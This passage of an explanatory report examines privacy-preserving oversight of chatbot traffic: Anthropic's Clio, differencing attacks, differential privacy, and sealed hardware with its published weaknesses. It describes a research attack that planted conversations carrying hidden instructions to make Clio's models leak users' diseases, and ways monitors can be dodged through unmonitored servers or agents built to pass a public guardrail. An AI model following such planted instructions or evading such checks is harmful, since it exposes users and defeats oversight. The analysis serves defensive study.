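3. Dropping small groups. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Summarising. A larger model reads a sample of 50 answers from each group, and 50 from just outside it for contrast. It writes a title and a two-sentence description, again without private details.
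5. Auditing. A model rates the privacy of each description, and Clio removes those that fail.

For example, one user in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, asked for a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio summarized the request in a sentence and put the conversation in a group called "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". It then placed that group under a broader heading about digital marketing. Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost roughly $49 at 2024 prices.

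Analysts see the groups and their descriptions but not the conversations. Anthropic's software still has to read every conversation in the sample, so Clio does not help a customer who objects to Anthropic storing or processing the text.

### How Anthropic tested it

Nobody knows the true mix of topics in real traffic, so Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on conversations they had generated themselves. Clio assigned 94 per cent of 19,476 synthetic chats to the right one of 20 topics, where guessing would get 5 per cent right. On a second set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84 per cent. The team attributed part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid writing and describing such material. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate.

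To test privacy, the team ran an automated auditor on 5,000 real conversations at three stages. The auditor scored text from 1 to 5, where a 3 meant the text might narrow its author down to a few thousand people. Text that scored below 3 counted as containing private information. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations fell below 3, as did about 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions.

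The auditor had scored 98 per cent on a separate set of 1,237 examples, but Clio's safeguards and the test of those safeguards both relied on a language model to judge what is private. The test also measured only accidental leaks, since nobody was trying to make the system reveal anything.

### The safety version can identify accounts

Clio has helped Anthropic find abuse that no single conversation revealed. In one large group of conversations, users on many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke the rules on its own, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were being used together to produce spam, and removed them. Clio also found accounts that shared one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic ran Clio after launching a model that could operate a computer, and before the 2024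 American elections, to look for misuse that nobody had predicted.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find errors in the safety classifiers. For each group of conversations, they compared how often the classifiers had flagged them with how worrying Claude rated them. The classifiers wrongly flagged advice on résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31 per cent of a group in which users wanted unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Finding such errors doesn't require anyone's identity, so Clio's privacy protections barely hinder this use.

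Removing a spam network requires knowing which accounts are in it, so for safety work Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and staff can trace a group back to its accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio" and says only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. Tamkin and colleagues add that Anthropic does not automatically act against accounts based on a group alone.

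The privacy results above therefore provide little evidence about the safety version. That version is closer to a search tool for stored conversations, and users depend on Anthropic's access rules to protect their privacy.

### Systems that followed

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and begun using it to run studies for outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received descriptions and percentages but no conversations.

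OpenAI has studied ChatGPT use by sorting conversations under fixed labels and publishing only results that cover at least 100 users. Fixed labels give the model less opportunity to reveal private details, whether by mistake or because someone manipulated it, but they can't be used to detect a kind of misuse that nobody has thought to label.

### How minimum group sizes fail

Leaving small groups out of a report doesn't guarantee anonymity, because two large groups can differ by one person. Suppose a law firm with 200 employees gets a monthly report on its AI assistant. The report gives the number of current employees who have ever asked about treatment for addiction, and it leaves out any number below 50. At the end of March the number is 58. In April one employee, Maria, leaves and nobody joins, and at the end of the month the number is 57. Anyone who sees both reports and knows that only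 Maria left can work out that she had asked about treatment for addiction.

Employees who have ever asked about addiction stay in the count until they leave the company. Maria is the only person who left, so a drop in the count shows that she had asked about addiction. Neither figure reveals this alone, and both were above the minimum. This is called a differencing attack, and anyone who receives both reports can carry it out by subtracting one figure from the other.

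Subtraction can also recover a number that the provider has withheld. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, of which 70 per cent show low frustration and 29 per cent medium. The report omits the "high" category because it is too small, but a reader can subtract to find that the category contains one conversation. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it leads to a fact about an identifiable person.

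A minimum group size does not help when everyone in the group shares the same secret. If a report shows that all 60 users at a small clinic asked about the same disease, a reader who knows that someone is a user there learns what that person asked about. A minimum also protects a user only if the other members of the group are real, and an attacker can add fake ones.

### An attack on a copy of Clio

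In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio by planting conversations in its input. They mixed invented medical chats with real ones from WildChat and tried to discover the disease mentioned in each of 100 target chats. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases. The planted chats resembled the target's chat, so Clio tended to group them with it, and there were enough of them to meet the minimum group size. They also contained hidden instructions that led Clio's models to put the medical details into the group's description.

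The result depended heavily on which models the copy used. With Claude models, the better version of the attack named the right disease for 39 per cent of targets, compared with 22 per cent for an informed guess from the known facts. A more cautious version, which answered only when a disease appeared in a matching description, gave an answer for 17 per cent of targets and was right every time. The paper's headline figure of 65 per cent comes from the cautious attack on a copy that used Qwen models, which Clio's prompts were not designed for.

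The attack became much harder as other traffic grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Clio ran on Claude models, the cautious version succeeded for 26 per cent of targets among 1,000 chats, 8 per cent among 10,000 and 2 per cent among 100,000.

Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's final auditor 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease. It rejected none of them and gave more than half the top privacy score. Its stated rationale was that the descriptions contained no names and that age and sex are common facts. But a description of a 47-year-old man with particular symptoms identifies him to someone who already knows those details.

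Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It announces a study's time period only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling and pass a staff review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that criminals already run large numbers of fake accounts.

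Random sampling is probably the strongest of Anthropic's defences. If a study samples one conversation in 100, an attacker who needs 49 planted chats in the sample must send about 4,900. He can do that, but he can't raise the 1 per cent chance that the sample includes his target's conversation. With a 2 per cent success rate when it does, his overall chance is about one in 5,000. This is reassuring for any one user, though it depends on the attacker's costs and on nobody finding a better method.

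Anthropic also hired a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the data it was about to publish. In two weeks the team identified nobody, although it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially as a result. The audit does not contradict *CLIOPATRA*, because the Imperial team worked from finished results and did not plant conversations. Kairouz works at Google and helped develop a rival to Clio, which gives him an interest in the comparison but does not change the measurements.

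### Differential privacy

The failure of one attack doesn't show that a system will withstand others. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's rival system, tried a simple attack on an imitation of Clio that did little better than guessing. A year later, the more careful attack in *CLIOPATRA* succeeded. Differential privacy limits how much any attack, including one not yet invented, can reveal about a person's data.

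The idea is to add random noise to a report so that it would have looked much the same without any one person's data. Let *M* be the program that produces the report, *D* the full data and *D′* the same data with one record removed. The program is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible reports,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

and if the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) controls the strength of the protection. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference, and at ε = 1 it can make any given result at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails, typically one in 100,000 or less.

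In Maria's case, the provider could add noise to each month's count. At ε = 1 the noise would typically be about one person in either direction, so a fall from 58 to 57 would no longer prove anything. If a colleague had put the chance that Maria had asked about addiction at 10 per cent, a single count could raise that estimate to at most 23 per cent.

The protection weakens as reports accumulate, because their ε values add up. If 12 monthly counts had included Maria, the total would be ε = 12, and the limit would be a factor of about 163,000. A provider therefore has to set a total "privacy budget" and stop publishing, or add more noise to each report, when it runs out.

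Urania treats each conversation as a separate record, so its privacy guarantee applies to one conversation at a time. If someone has had ten conversations with a chatbot, the ε that limits what a report reveals about all ten together is ten times the ε for one.

### What the noise costs

Urania works much like Clio but adds noise wherever private data could reach the output. It finds the centres of the groups with a noisy version of k-means, adds noise to the group sizes and drops the small groups. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final description receives only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations, so an instruction planted in a conversation cannot reach it.

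This protection removes a lot of detail. At the weakest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, with a total ε of about 17, Urania produced about 3,700 groups and covered 72 per cent of the topics that an ordinary Clio-like system found. At the strictest, with a total ε of about 5, it produced 300 groups and covered 8 per cent. Even then, one conversation could make a given result up to 148 times as likely.

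The descriptions also became vaguer. The ordinary system put a user's question about converting the last character of a file to hexadecimal under command-line tasks, while Urania put it under "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". Urania grouped a question about whether the assistant spoke Russian with AI applications and open-source technology. Language models asked to compare the two sets of descriptions usually chose Urania's, but Liu and colleagues suspected that people would notice the missing detail. A safety team certainly would, because listing a new kind of fraud under "software development" would not help anyone find it.

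A newer method, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), recovers some of this detail by starting from a list of an analyst's questions. It sorts each conversation into relevant categories and publishes an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real one. At ε = 1, an AI agent using only this table answered 63 per cent of factual questions about WildChat correctly, compared with 6 per cent using Urania's output. The comparison somewhat favours SHIP, because the researchers designed it for such questions and built the answer key with a similar set of categories.

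SHIP had trouble with conversations that moved through several topics. Even at ε = 10, its output made topic sequences look shorter than they were and lost the long ones, because each complete sequence was too rare to distinguish from the noise. This is a serious weakness for monitoring, because an intruder who asks about a software flaw, then a company's products, then remote access and then security logs also leaves a rare sequence of ordinary topics.

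Noise distorts results less when there is more data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They reported a total ε of at most 0.04, far stricter than any setting in the original tests, and still obtained about 800 groups. If that entire privacy budget were used for a single count, the typical error would be about 25 conversations. That is half of a group of 50, but only 1% of a group of 2,500, which is about the average size here.

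Differential privacy also helped against the attack on Clio. At ε = 25, Annamalai and colleagues found that 15 to 51 per cent of the diseases their cautious attack extracted from Urania were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100 per cent for Clio in the same test. At ε = 50, one model's figure was again 100 per cent. Both settings are much looser than those in most real deployments, so the experiment mainly shows that the protection depends on the value of ε rather than on whether a system is labelled differentially private.

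### Why aggregates cannot find a lone offender

The formula that protects Maria also protects a user who is planning a poisoning. Suppose a monitor reads a differentially private report and raises an alarm if the report looks suspicious. Let *S* be the set of all reports that would set off the alarm, *D* the data including one dangerous user's record, and *D′* the data without it. An alarm on *D′* is false, because the dangerous user isn't there. Leaving out the tiny δ, the definition gives

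chance of detection ≤ e^ε × chance of a false alarm

This limit holds for any detection method because it applies to any set of reports. If the monitor raises false alarms 0.1 per cent of the time and ε is 1, its chance of detecting a lone offender is at most 2.72 × 0.1 per cent, or 0.27 per cent. On average, it would catch fewer than three of 1,000 such offenders.

| ε | Largest effect of one record (e^ε) | Highest possible detection rate with 0.1% false alarms |
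|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 times | 0.10% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.74% |
| 5 | 148 times | 15% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | No useful limit |

A real report would usually fall well below these ceilings, because nobody designs it around one person's misuse. If the comparison is with the same user behaving innocently, rather than with the user being absent, one record is replaced by another. This doubles the effective ε and raises the ceiling at ε = 1 to 0.74 per cent.

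Better engineering cannot remove this limit. A report that reliably changed when one poisoner was present would have to depend on a single person's record, and a program that produces such reports can equally expose someone with an unusual illness. Raising ε until the monitor could detect the poisoner would also remove the innocent user's protection.

The limit weakens quickly as the number of records grows, because the values of ε add up here too. At ε = 1, seven records together can have an effect of up to a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100, which is enough to remove the ceiling at this false-alarm rate. At Google's ε of 0.04, it would take 173 records. A campaign that produces thousands of similar conversations, such as the spam accounts that Clio found, can therefore show up clearly in a report that still protects each participant.

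Clio has no ε, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to it, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness. They say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A provider that wants to catch the lone poisoner has to examine individual conversations. Aggregates can still help it decide what to look for. If a report shows a new type of scam, the provider can train a classifier to detect it and run it on individual traffic, with the problems that false flags bring.

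### What outsiders can learn, and what they can check

The public can learn things from published aggregates that would otherwise stay inside the companies. The Stanford group in Anthropic's pilot found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

The same data does not reliably show how common misuse is. Anthropic warns researchers that Clio's prompts favour descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour, so a group's title may sound worse than most of the conversations in it. If the model is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault in every one. Two runs on the same data produce different groups. The 2024 accuracy figures are for conversation topics, so they do not support judgments about how Claude or its users behaved.

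The pilot also left out much of the traffic where serious misuse might occur. It covered individual subscribers and free users but no business or API customers, so an intruder using a company's stolen API key would not appear in it.

Anthropic could object to the researchers' papers only on grounds of privacy, safety, confidential information or accuracy, and it published the exact data they had received. But it kept the final say over what that data contained. It altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups in each study, mainly those that described how users had got round its safeguards, and told the researchers why. Withholding such descriptions is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't use the data to judge how well the safeguards work.

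Other scientists can now check the researchers' conclusions against the published groups, but they cannot check whether the groups accurately reflect the conversations. Anthropic concedes that mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying text. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read every conversation, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

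Outsiders can check some of the details in threat reports, in which providers describe operations they have shut down. A security company can search its own records for malware described in a report, and a journalist can visit the website of a fake dating agency. But the provider chooses which cases to include, and readers cannot tell how many it left out or failed to notice. Totals, such as the number of accounts banned, do not show this either. If Anthropic bans fewer accounts next year, misuse may have fallen or detection may have got worse. A law requiring companies to publish these totals would not make them easier to verify unless someone also had access to the records behind them.

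With the commitments described earlier, an auditor could have the published figures recalculated from those records without reading any conversations. This would work best for simple counts under fixed labels. It would be harder for Clio's groups, because a second run would produce different groups even without any manipulation, and the auditor would need some way to distinguish normal variation from manipulated results.

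## Sealed computation: checking data the monitor cannot read

To recalculate a provider's figures, an auditor needs software that reads the conversations and returns only a result. Many customers also want nobody, including the provider, to be able to read the text while the software processes it. Some methods of keeping the text private rely on mathematics alone and are still too slow for large language models. Others rely on special processors, which Apple and WhatsApp already use to run AI models for the public.

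### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. As a toy example, suppose a customer wants a computer to add 12 and 30 without learning either number. She adds secret numbers to them, 500 to the first and 700 to the second, and sends 512 and 730. The computer returns 1,242, and she subtracts 1,200 to get 42. This trick works for addition but not for multiplication, and a large language model does billions of multiplications for each word it writes. Fully homomorphic schemes can handle both, but every step takes far more computation than it would on readable numbers.

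*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's maker, Anthropic, concluded, without giving figures, that the technique was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models require.

Homomorphic encryption has another drawback for catching misuse. The result is encrypted under the customer's key, so only the customer, who may be the one misusing the service, could read a classifier's warning. If the monitor held the key instead, it could decrypt the prompts too.

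Secure multi-party computation divides the data among several computers. A hospital could split the number 12 into 500 and −488 and send each piece to a different company. Neither piece alone reveals the original if the hospital chooses the split at random from a large enough range. To add two split numbers, each company adds the pieces it holds. To multiply them, the companies must exchange messages, and a language model needs so many multiplications that this traffic becomes a large part of the overhead. The method suits monitoring better, because the companies can arrange to reveal only the final flag, and only to an auditor. But if the companies collude, they can combine their pieces and read everything.

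A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. The provider could send an auditor hashes of its records, as described earlier, and then prove that a particular classifier flagged 17 of them. The auditor would learn only the number 17. The provider can still read every record, so the proof protects customers' data only from the auditor.

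These proofs are orders of magnitude slower than sealed hardware, according to *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) still put the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. If that means a factor of 1,000, an answer that normally takes two seconds would take more than half an hour. A provider could save time by proving only the work of a small classifier, or only its results on a random sample of records.

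### How sealed hardware works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids most of this cost because the text inside it is readable. The protection comes from the processor, which keeps everyone else out. Modern TEEs can hold a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. They work in four steps:

1. Isolation. The processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory, using a key that stays inside the chip. The company that runs the computer can start and stop the virtual machine but sees only scrambled data.
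2. Measurement. As the virtual machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. Changing the software changes the hash.
3. Attestation. The chip signs a report containing the hash. It uses a secret key that belongs to that chip, and the manufacturer supplies a certificate showing that the key is genuine.
4. Checking. The user's app verifies the signature and compares the hash with the version it expects. Only then does it send any data, encrypted so that only the sealed machine can read it.

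WhatsApp uses this method to summarise users' unread messages. It encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them, but phones are not powerful enough to run the larger models. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes how the phone connects to a sealed machine in Meta's data centre.

The phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running the real app without identifying the user. While Meta's system chooses a server, the phone connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address. These precautions make it hard for Meta to send one chosen person to a rigged server. The phone also sends a random number that the chip must include in its signed report, so nobody can reuse an old report.

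The app then checks the report against a master key from the chip maker, AMD, and looks for proof that the software's hash is in a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet company. If Meta wanted to run a version that copied messages, it would have to enter that version in the log or phones would not connect. Meta has also committed to giving eligible researchers the programs behind the entries.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor and need their own protection. NVIDIA's H100 has a sealed mode, and WhatsApp's virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation before trusting it. But the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the links between GPUs that share a model. Meta relies partly on the speed of the memory connections and GPU links, which makes them harder to tap, and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping the links.

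Apple launched a similar service in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones and computers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's data must never be available to anyone else, "not even to Apple staff", and the system must keep none of it after answering. The service originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple data centres, but Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reported that it was expanding to Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the service uses Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip there. Apple says its privacy requirements are unchanged, but a user whose request goes to Google's cloud depends on four companies' hardware or software instead of one.

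A hash taken at startup does not show what the software does later. Gloria Z describes a partial remedy from Tinfoil, which sells private access to AI models. A small program runs first and enforces a configuration file that the hash covers. It also collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the signed report.

The owner of a model may also want protection, since anyone who copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline, the weights stay encrypted until a key-management service has checked the sealed program's attestation. Protecting the model and protecting users' data are separate options in this design, and in one version the cloud company decrypts the prompts before passing them to the sealed program. A bank that buys "confidential inference" should therefore check whether the service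 protects the bank's data, the model, or both.

### Putting a misuse classifier inside

Gloria Z proposes placing the safety checks in the same sealed system as the model, so that every request must pass through them. An auditor reviews the code and then asks each server for an attestation, sending a new random number each time. If the hash in the attestation matches the version the auditor reviewed, the server has loaded the right classifier. The auditor does almost the same check as a user's app and sees none of the prompts.

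The designers still have to decide what the classifier may report. WhatsApp's system includes models that classify what users send, and Meta designed it so that its staff cannot learn the results, even by measuring the traffic between the sealed machines. A classifier like this can stop the model from answering a request, but it cannot warn anyone about the user. To detect a stolen key or an intruder, the designers would have to let the classifier report something outside the sealed machines, such as a category and a severity. That report would reveal as much about the user as the same flag from an ordinary classifier, and would be wrong as often.

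A second sealed system could remove some of the false flags. Gloria Z proposes sending flagged material to another private model, which would decide what to do about it. This works like the two-stage classifiers described earlier, except that no employee can read the text at either stage.

The classifier also needs memory to connect four innocent-looking requests made over ten days. Apple's and WhatsApp's systems keep nothing between requests. A provider could store earlier conversations in encrypted form and have a key-management service release the key only to an attested classifier, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for model weights. Whoever controls the disk could still withhold old records, so the classifier would need a way to detect missing ones.

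### Proving that a check ran

Developers of AI agents sometimes advertise safety checks that users cannot verify. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a developer prove that a particular check ran. The check, or guardrail, is public software that runs inside a TEE. The developer loads a private agent into the same TEE, and the guardrail examines the agent's inputs and outputs. With each answer, the user can get a signed report containing a hash of the guardrail program and a hash of the question and answer.

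In tests, the team altered the guardrail's code ten times, and the report and the answer 100 times each. Verification caught every change. The TEE made individual steps 25 to 38 per cent slower, with a reported average of 34 per cent. Producing the signed report took another tenth of a second. The rented computer cost 18.5 times as much because the guardrail and its operating system needed more memory. The price rose from about 1 cent to 19 cents an hour, an increase of roughly $130 a month, which is small for a business.

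The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but not how good it is. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in the experiment, caught only 54 per cent of unsafe material, and 59 per cent of what it flagged was unsafe. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as "proof of safety".

Their system doesn't keep conversations secret either. The developer may see both sides, and in the experiment every model call, including those to Llama Guard, sent text to outside companies. The user learns that the sealed program called these services but has to trust them with the text. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can verify a check with modest overhead, but not that a provider can run the whole service without seeing the data.

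Schnabl and colleagues used TEEs to verify tests of the model itself. An auditor may want to keep its test questions secret so that the developer can't train on them, while the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. In this design, both send encrypted material to a TEE, which runs the test and publishes a signed score. When someone later uses the model through another TEE, they receive proof that it is the same model that got that score.

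The team tested this with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their TEE could not include a GPU, so they also measured an ordinary processor and a GPU for comparison.

| | Processor with TEE | Same processor type, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on the MMLU exam | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

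Doing the work in the TEE cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as on a GPU. (The paper gives 21.7 for the GPU comparison, but that figure is for a processor without a TEE.) A 500-token answer would take about four and a half minutes in the TEE and two and a half seconds on the GPU. Accuracy fell mainly because the team had to compress the model to fit it into memory.

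Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a system using GPUs with built-in sealing to cost perhaps five times as much as an unsealed one, which would still be expensive for a provider to use on all its traffic. The design also verifies only how a model performs on a test. Users can still commit fraud with a model that has an excellent score, and finding them would require a classifier on live traffic.

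### What a valid attestation leaves open

An attestation shows which program a chip loaded, but not whether that program works well or keeps data private. A program that leaked every prompt would still have a valid hash. Someone therefore has to read the code, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making it available to every party whose secrets it handles. They also want each party to be able to build the program from the published code and check that the result matches the program in use. WhatsApp has made progress towards this, but its auditors found that full reproducibility was still difficult.

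Some of the most important parts may remain secret. Meta lets researchers inspect its programs but not its models or the instructions it gives them. The log contains hashes of both, so an outsider can tell when they change. If a provider treated a misuse classifier the same way, an auditor could confirm that the provider applied the same classifier to every customer without knowing what the classifier was designed to detect.

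Even inspected code that works as described may be designed to let some data out. When a WhatsApp user's question needs recent information, the sealed model writes a web search and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta limits each search to 100 characters and each question to five searches. It does not link the searches to the user's identity, and users can turn searching off. But five searches can still carry 500 characters, enough to describe a medical problem in some detail.

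#### Settings outside the measurement

The measurement must cover everything that affects how the program behaves. Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine WhatsApp's service before it launched. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe. One problem was that the system loaded some settings after the chip had taken its measurement. A malicious employee could have used those settings to add code that recorded every message, and the attestation would still have looked correct.

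Another unmeasured file described the computer's hardware to the operating system. Someone who controlled the host computer could have added fake devices to this file to gain access to memory that was supposed to be sealed. The app also relied on the chip's report of which security patches it had, instead of checking AMD's certificate. An attacker who had broken into an old, unpatched chip could have falsely reported that it was patched.

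The original attestations didn't include a random number from the phone either, so anyone who broke into one sealed machine once could have copied its report and keys, set up a fake server elsewhere, and received users' messages for as long as they liked.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. The audit is encouraging because outside experts found the flaws before anyone's messages were at risk, and none of the flaws showed that TEEs cannot work. But Meta has far more security engineers than most companies, and Trail of Bits expects other developers to make the same mistakes. Customers should therefore want an independent audit as well as an attestation.

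#### A second machine without a monitor

The operator can run another virtual machine beside the attested one, with a different model or no classifier. Because TEEs are isolated from one another, the attested machine cannot detect the other one. Gloria Z estimates that if a data centre with 10,000 GPUs hides 1 per cent of their work, the hidden share could reach the strictest AI training threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty in about 100 days.

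This gap matters more for detecting misuse than for protecting privacy. Users who care about privacy have good reason to check the server's attestation and complain if it is wrong, but a criminal whose requests go to an unmonitored server has no reason to report it. If the provider is willing to serve him that way, its other customers will not discover it by verifying their own connections.

An auditor would therefore have to account for all of the provider's machines. Patterns in electricity use and network traffic could reveal some hidden work, as could the network taps described earlier. Auditors could also send surprise challenges that a GPU can answer in time only if it has the declared model in memory. Gloria Z regards reliably limiting undeclared computing as an unsolved problem.

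#### The manufacturer's keys

Every attestation depends on a key that a chip maker controls. Anyone who obtained the right key could sign a report for any software, even without owning a sealed machine. Meta excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers from the threats its system is meant to withstand.

### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a computer could break the seal using a device that cost less than $1,000. The researchers built it from parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for spying on a computer's memory at about $170,000. They used the device to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false reports, and they passed NVIDIA's check while running work on an unprotected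 GPU. They also extracted secret keys from a sealed virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

Intel (2025) responded that its product is not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated that it cannot fix the underlying weakness in current processors with a software update. Users can instead accept attestations only from specific chips they know are in a secure building. WhatsApp's system originally lacked this protection. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, an attacker anywhere in the world could have used a compromised AMD chip to impersonate the system. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an external log.

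The second major attack needs no physical access. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) acted as a cloud company that controls a computer but cannot read the sealed machine on it. Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, and the words determine which parts of memory the software uses. The researchers observed this activity and reconstructed prompts from it without breaking the encryption. The reconstructions were on average 91.5 per cent similar to the originals for one model and 94.2 per cent for another.

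In response to *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack if developers follow its guidance. AMD classes the techniques as already known and outside the scope of its protection. Hornetz and colleagues built a version of the token-splitting software that avoids the leak, at a loss of speed they considered acceptable. But much of the responsibility still falls on developers. A company could buy the right chips, encrypt everything and check every attestation, and still reveal its customers' prompts through a routine step like token splitting, which few people would consider sensitive.

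Both attacks affected TDX, the Intel technology that Apple uses on Google's cloud, though an attacker there would still have to get past Apple's and Google's other defences. Sealing a model also doesn't hide the size and timing of its answers as they travel over the internet, so an eavesdropper could still try to infer topics, as in *Whisper Leak*.

### Who would have to cheat

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who might exploit them, and what they stand to gain.

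A bank that buys AI from a commercial provider mostly worries about curious employees, thieves and demands for its data. TEEs help a good deal with these risks. An employee with an administrator's password can no longer open a conversation, and a thief who copies the disks cannot read them. The physical attack requires attaching equipment to the right computer in a guarded building. The attack through memory activity is more worrying because a cloud company's own staff could carry it out using only software. Even so, the provider has little reason to risk its business for one bank's prompts, and TEEs protect the bank much better than a written promise alone.

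A regulator checking that a provider monitors for misuse has a harder task, because the provider owns the machines. A provider that wanted to save money, or to keep a valuable but dubious customer, could run some servers without the classifier. It could also take as long as it needed to tamper with its own hardware. But the regulator can inspect the building, compare the number of attested chips with purchase records, question employees under oath and impose fines. Forging attestations would be a deliberate fraud that several people would probably know about, whereas turning off an ordinary classifier might pass as an oversight. TEE attestations are therefore useful evidence for a regulator with these powers, even though a determined provider could defeat the TEEs.

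These weaknesses probably rule out relying on sealed computation between rival states for now. A government can take chips apart in its own laboratories, spend any sum on an attack and put pressure on manufacturers. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so China would have little reason to accept their keys as proof of what an American data centre is doing. Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers based in one of the countries concerned would probably be unacceptable. Cankaya's design, described earlier, is largely intended to avoid this dependence.

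Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the result from the one it trusts. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it also puts the secret data in more places, and the data leaks if any one of the TEEs is broken. Two states that wanted both a trustworthy result and strict secrecy would have to trade some of one for more of the other.

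### Has trust only moved to the chip makers?

Gloria Z argues that society can be safe without giving up private AI, because a sealed service can enforce safety checks without letting anyone read the conversations. Such a service might even be easier to audit than an ordinary one, because it already has to prove to its users what software it runs. Companies are already building these systems because customers will pay for privacy, so regulators could add their requirements to them. Citizens could use the same method to check that a government was not using AI to spy on them.

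The main objection is that users must now trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA instead of the AI provider, and they cannot inspect those companies' designs and factories. According to heise online, both outside audits of WhatsApp's service, by Trail of Bits and NCC Group, concluded that its security ultimately rests on assumptions of trust.

The objection is right that users must trust the chip maker, but moving trust there still helps. An AI provider holds its customers' conversations and may have reasons to look at them. A chip maker has the keys but normally not the conversations, so it would need help from whoever runs the computers to read them. Exposing conversations would therefore usually require two companies to fail or collude, where one was enough before. But a few manufacturers supply nearly everyone, so a single stolen master key or design flaw could expose many services at once.

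Greater openness could reduce this dependence. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already contain parts based on open designs. Outsiders can look for flaws in a published design, but they can't easily tell whether the factory followed it or who kept a copy of the key. One possible way to avoid copied keys is to derive each chip's identity from tiny physical variations in the chip, so that the manufacturer never has to create and install a secret. Gloria Z still considers trust in the manufacturers' keys the biggest unresolved question.

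## Scope: limiting what a monitor may look for

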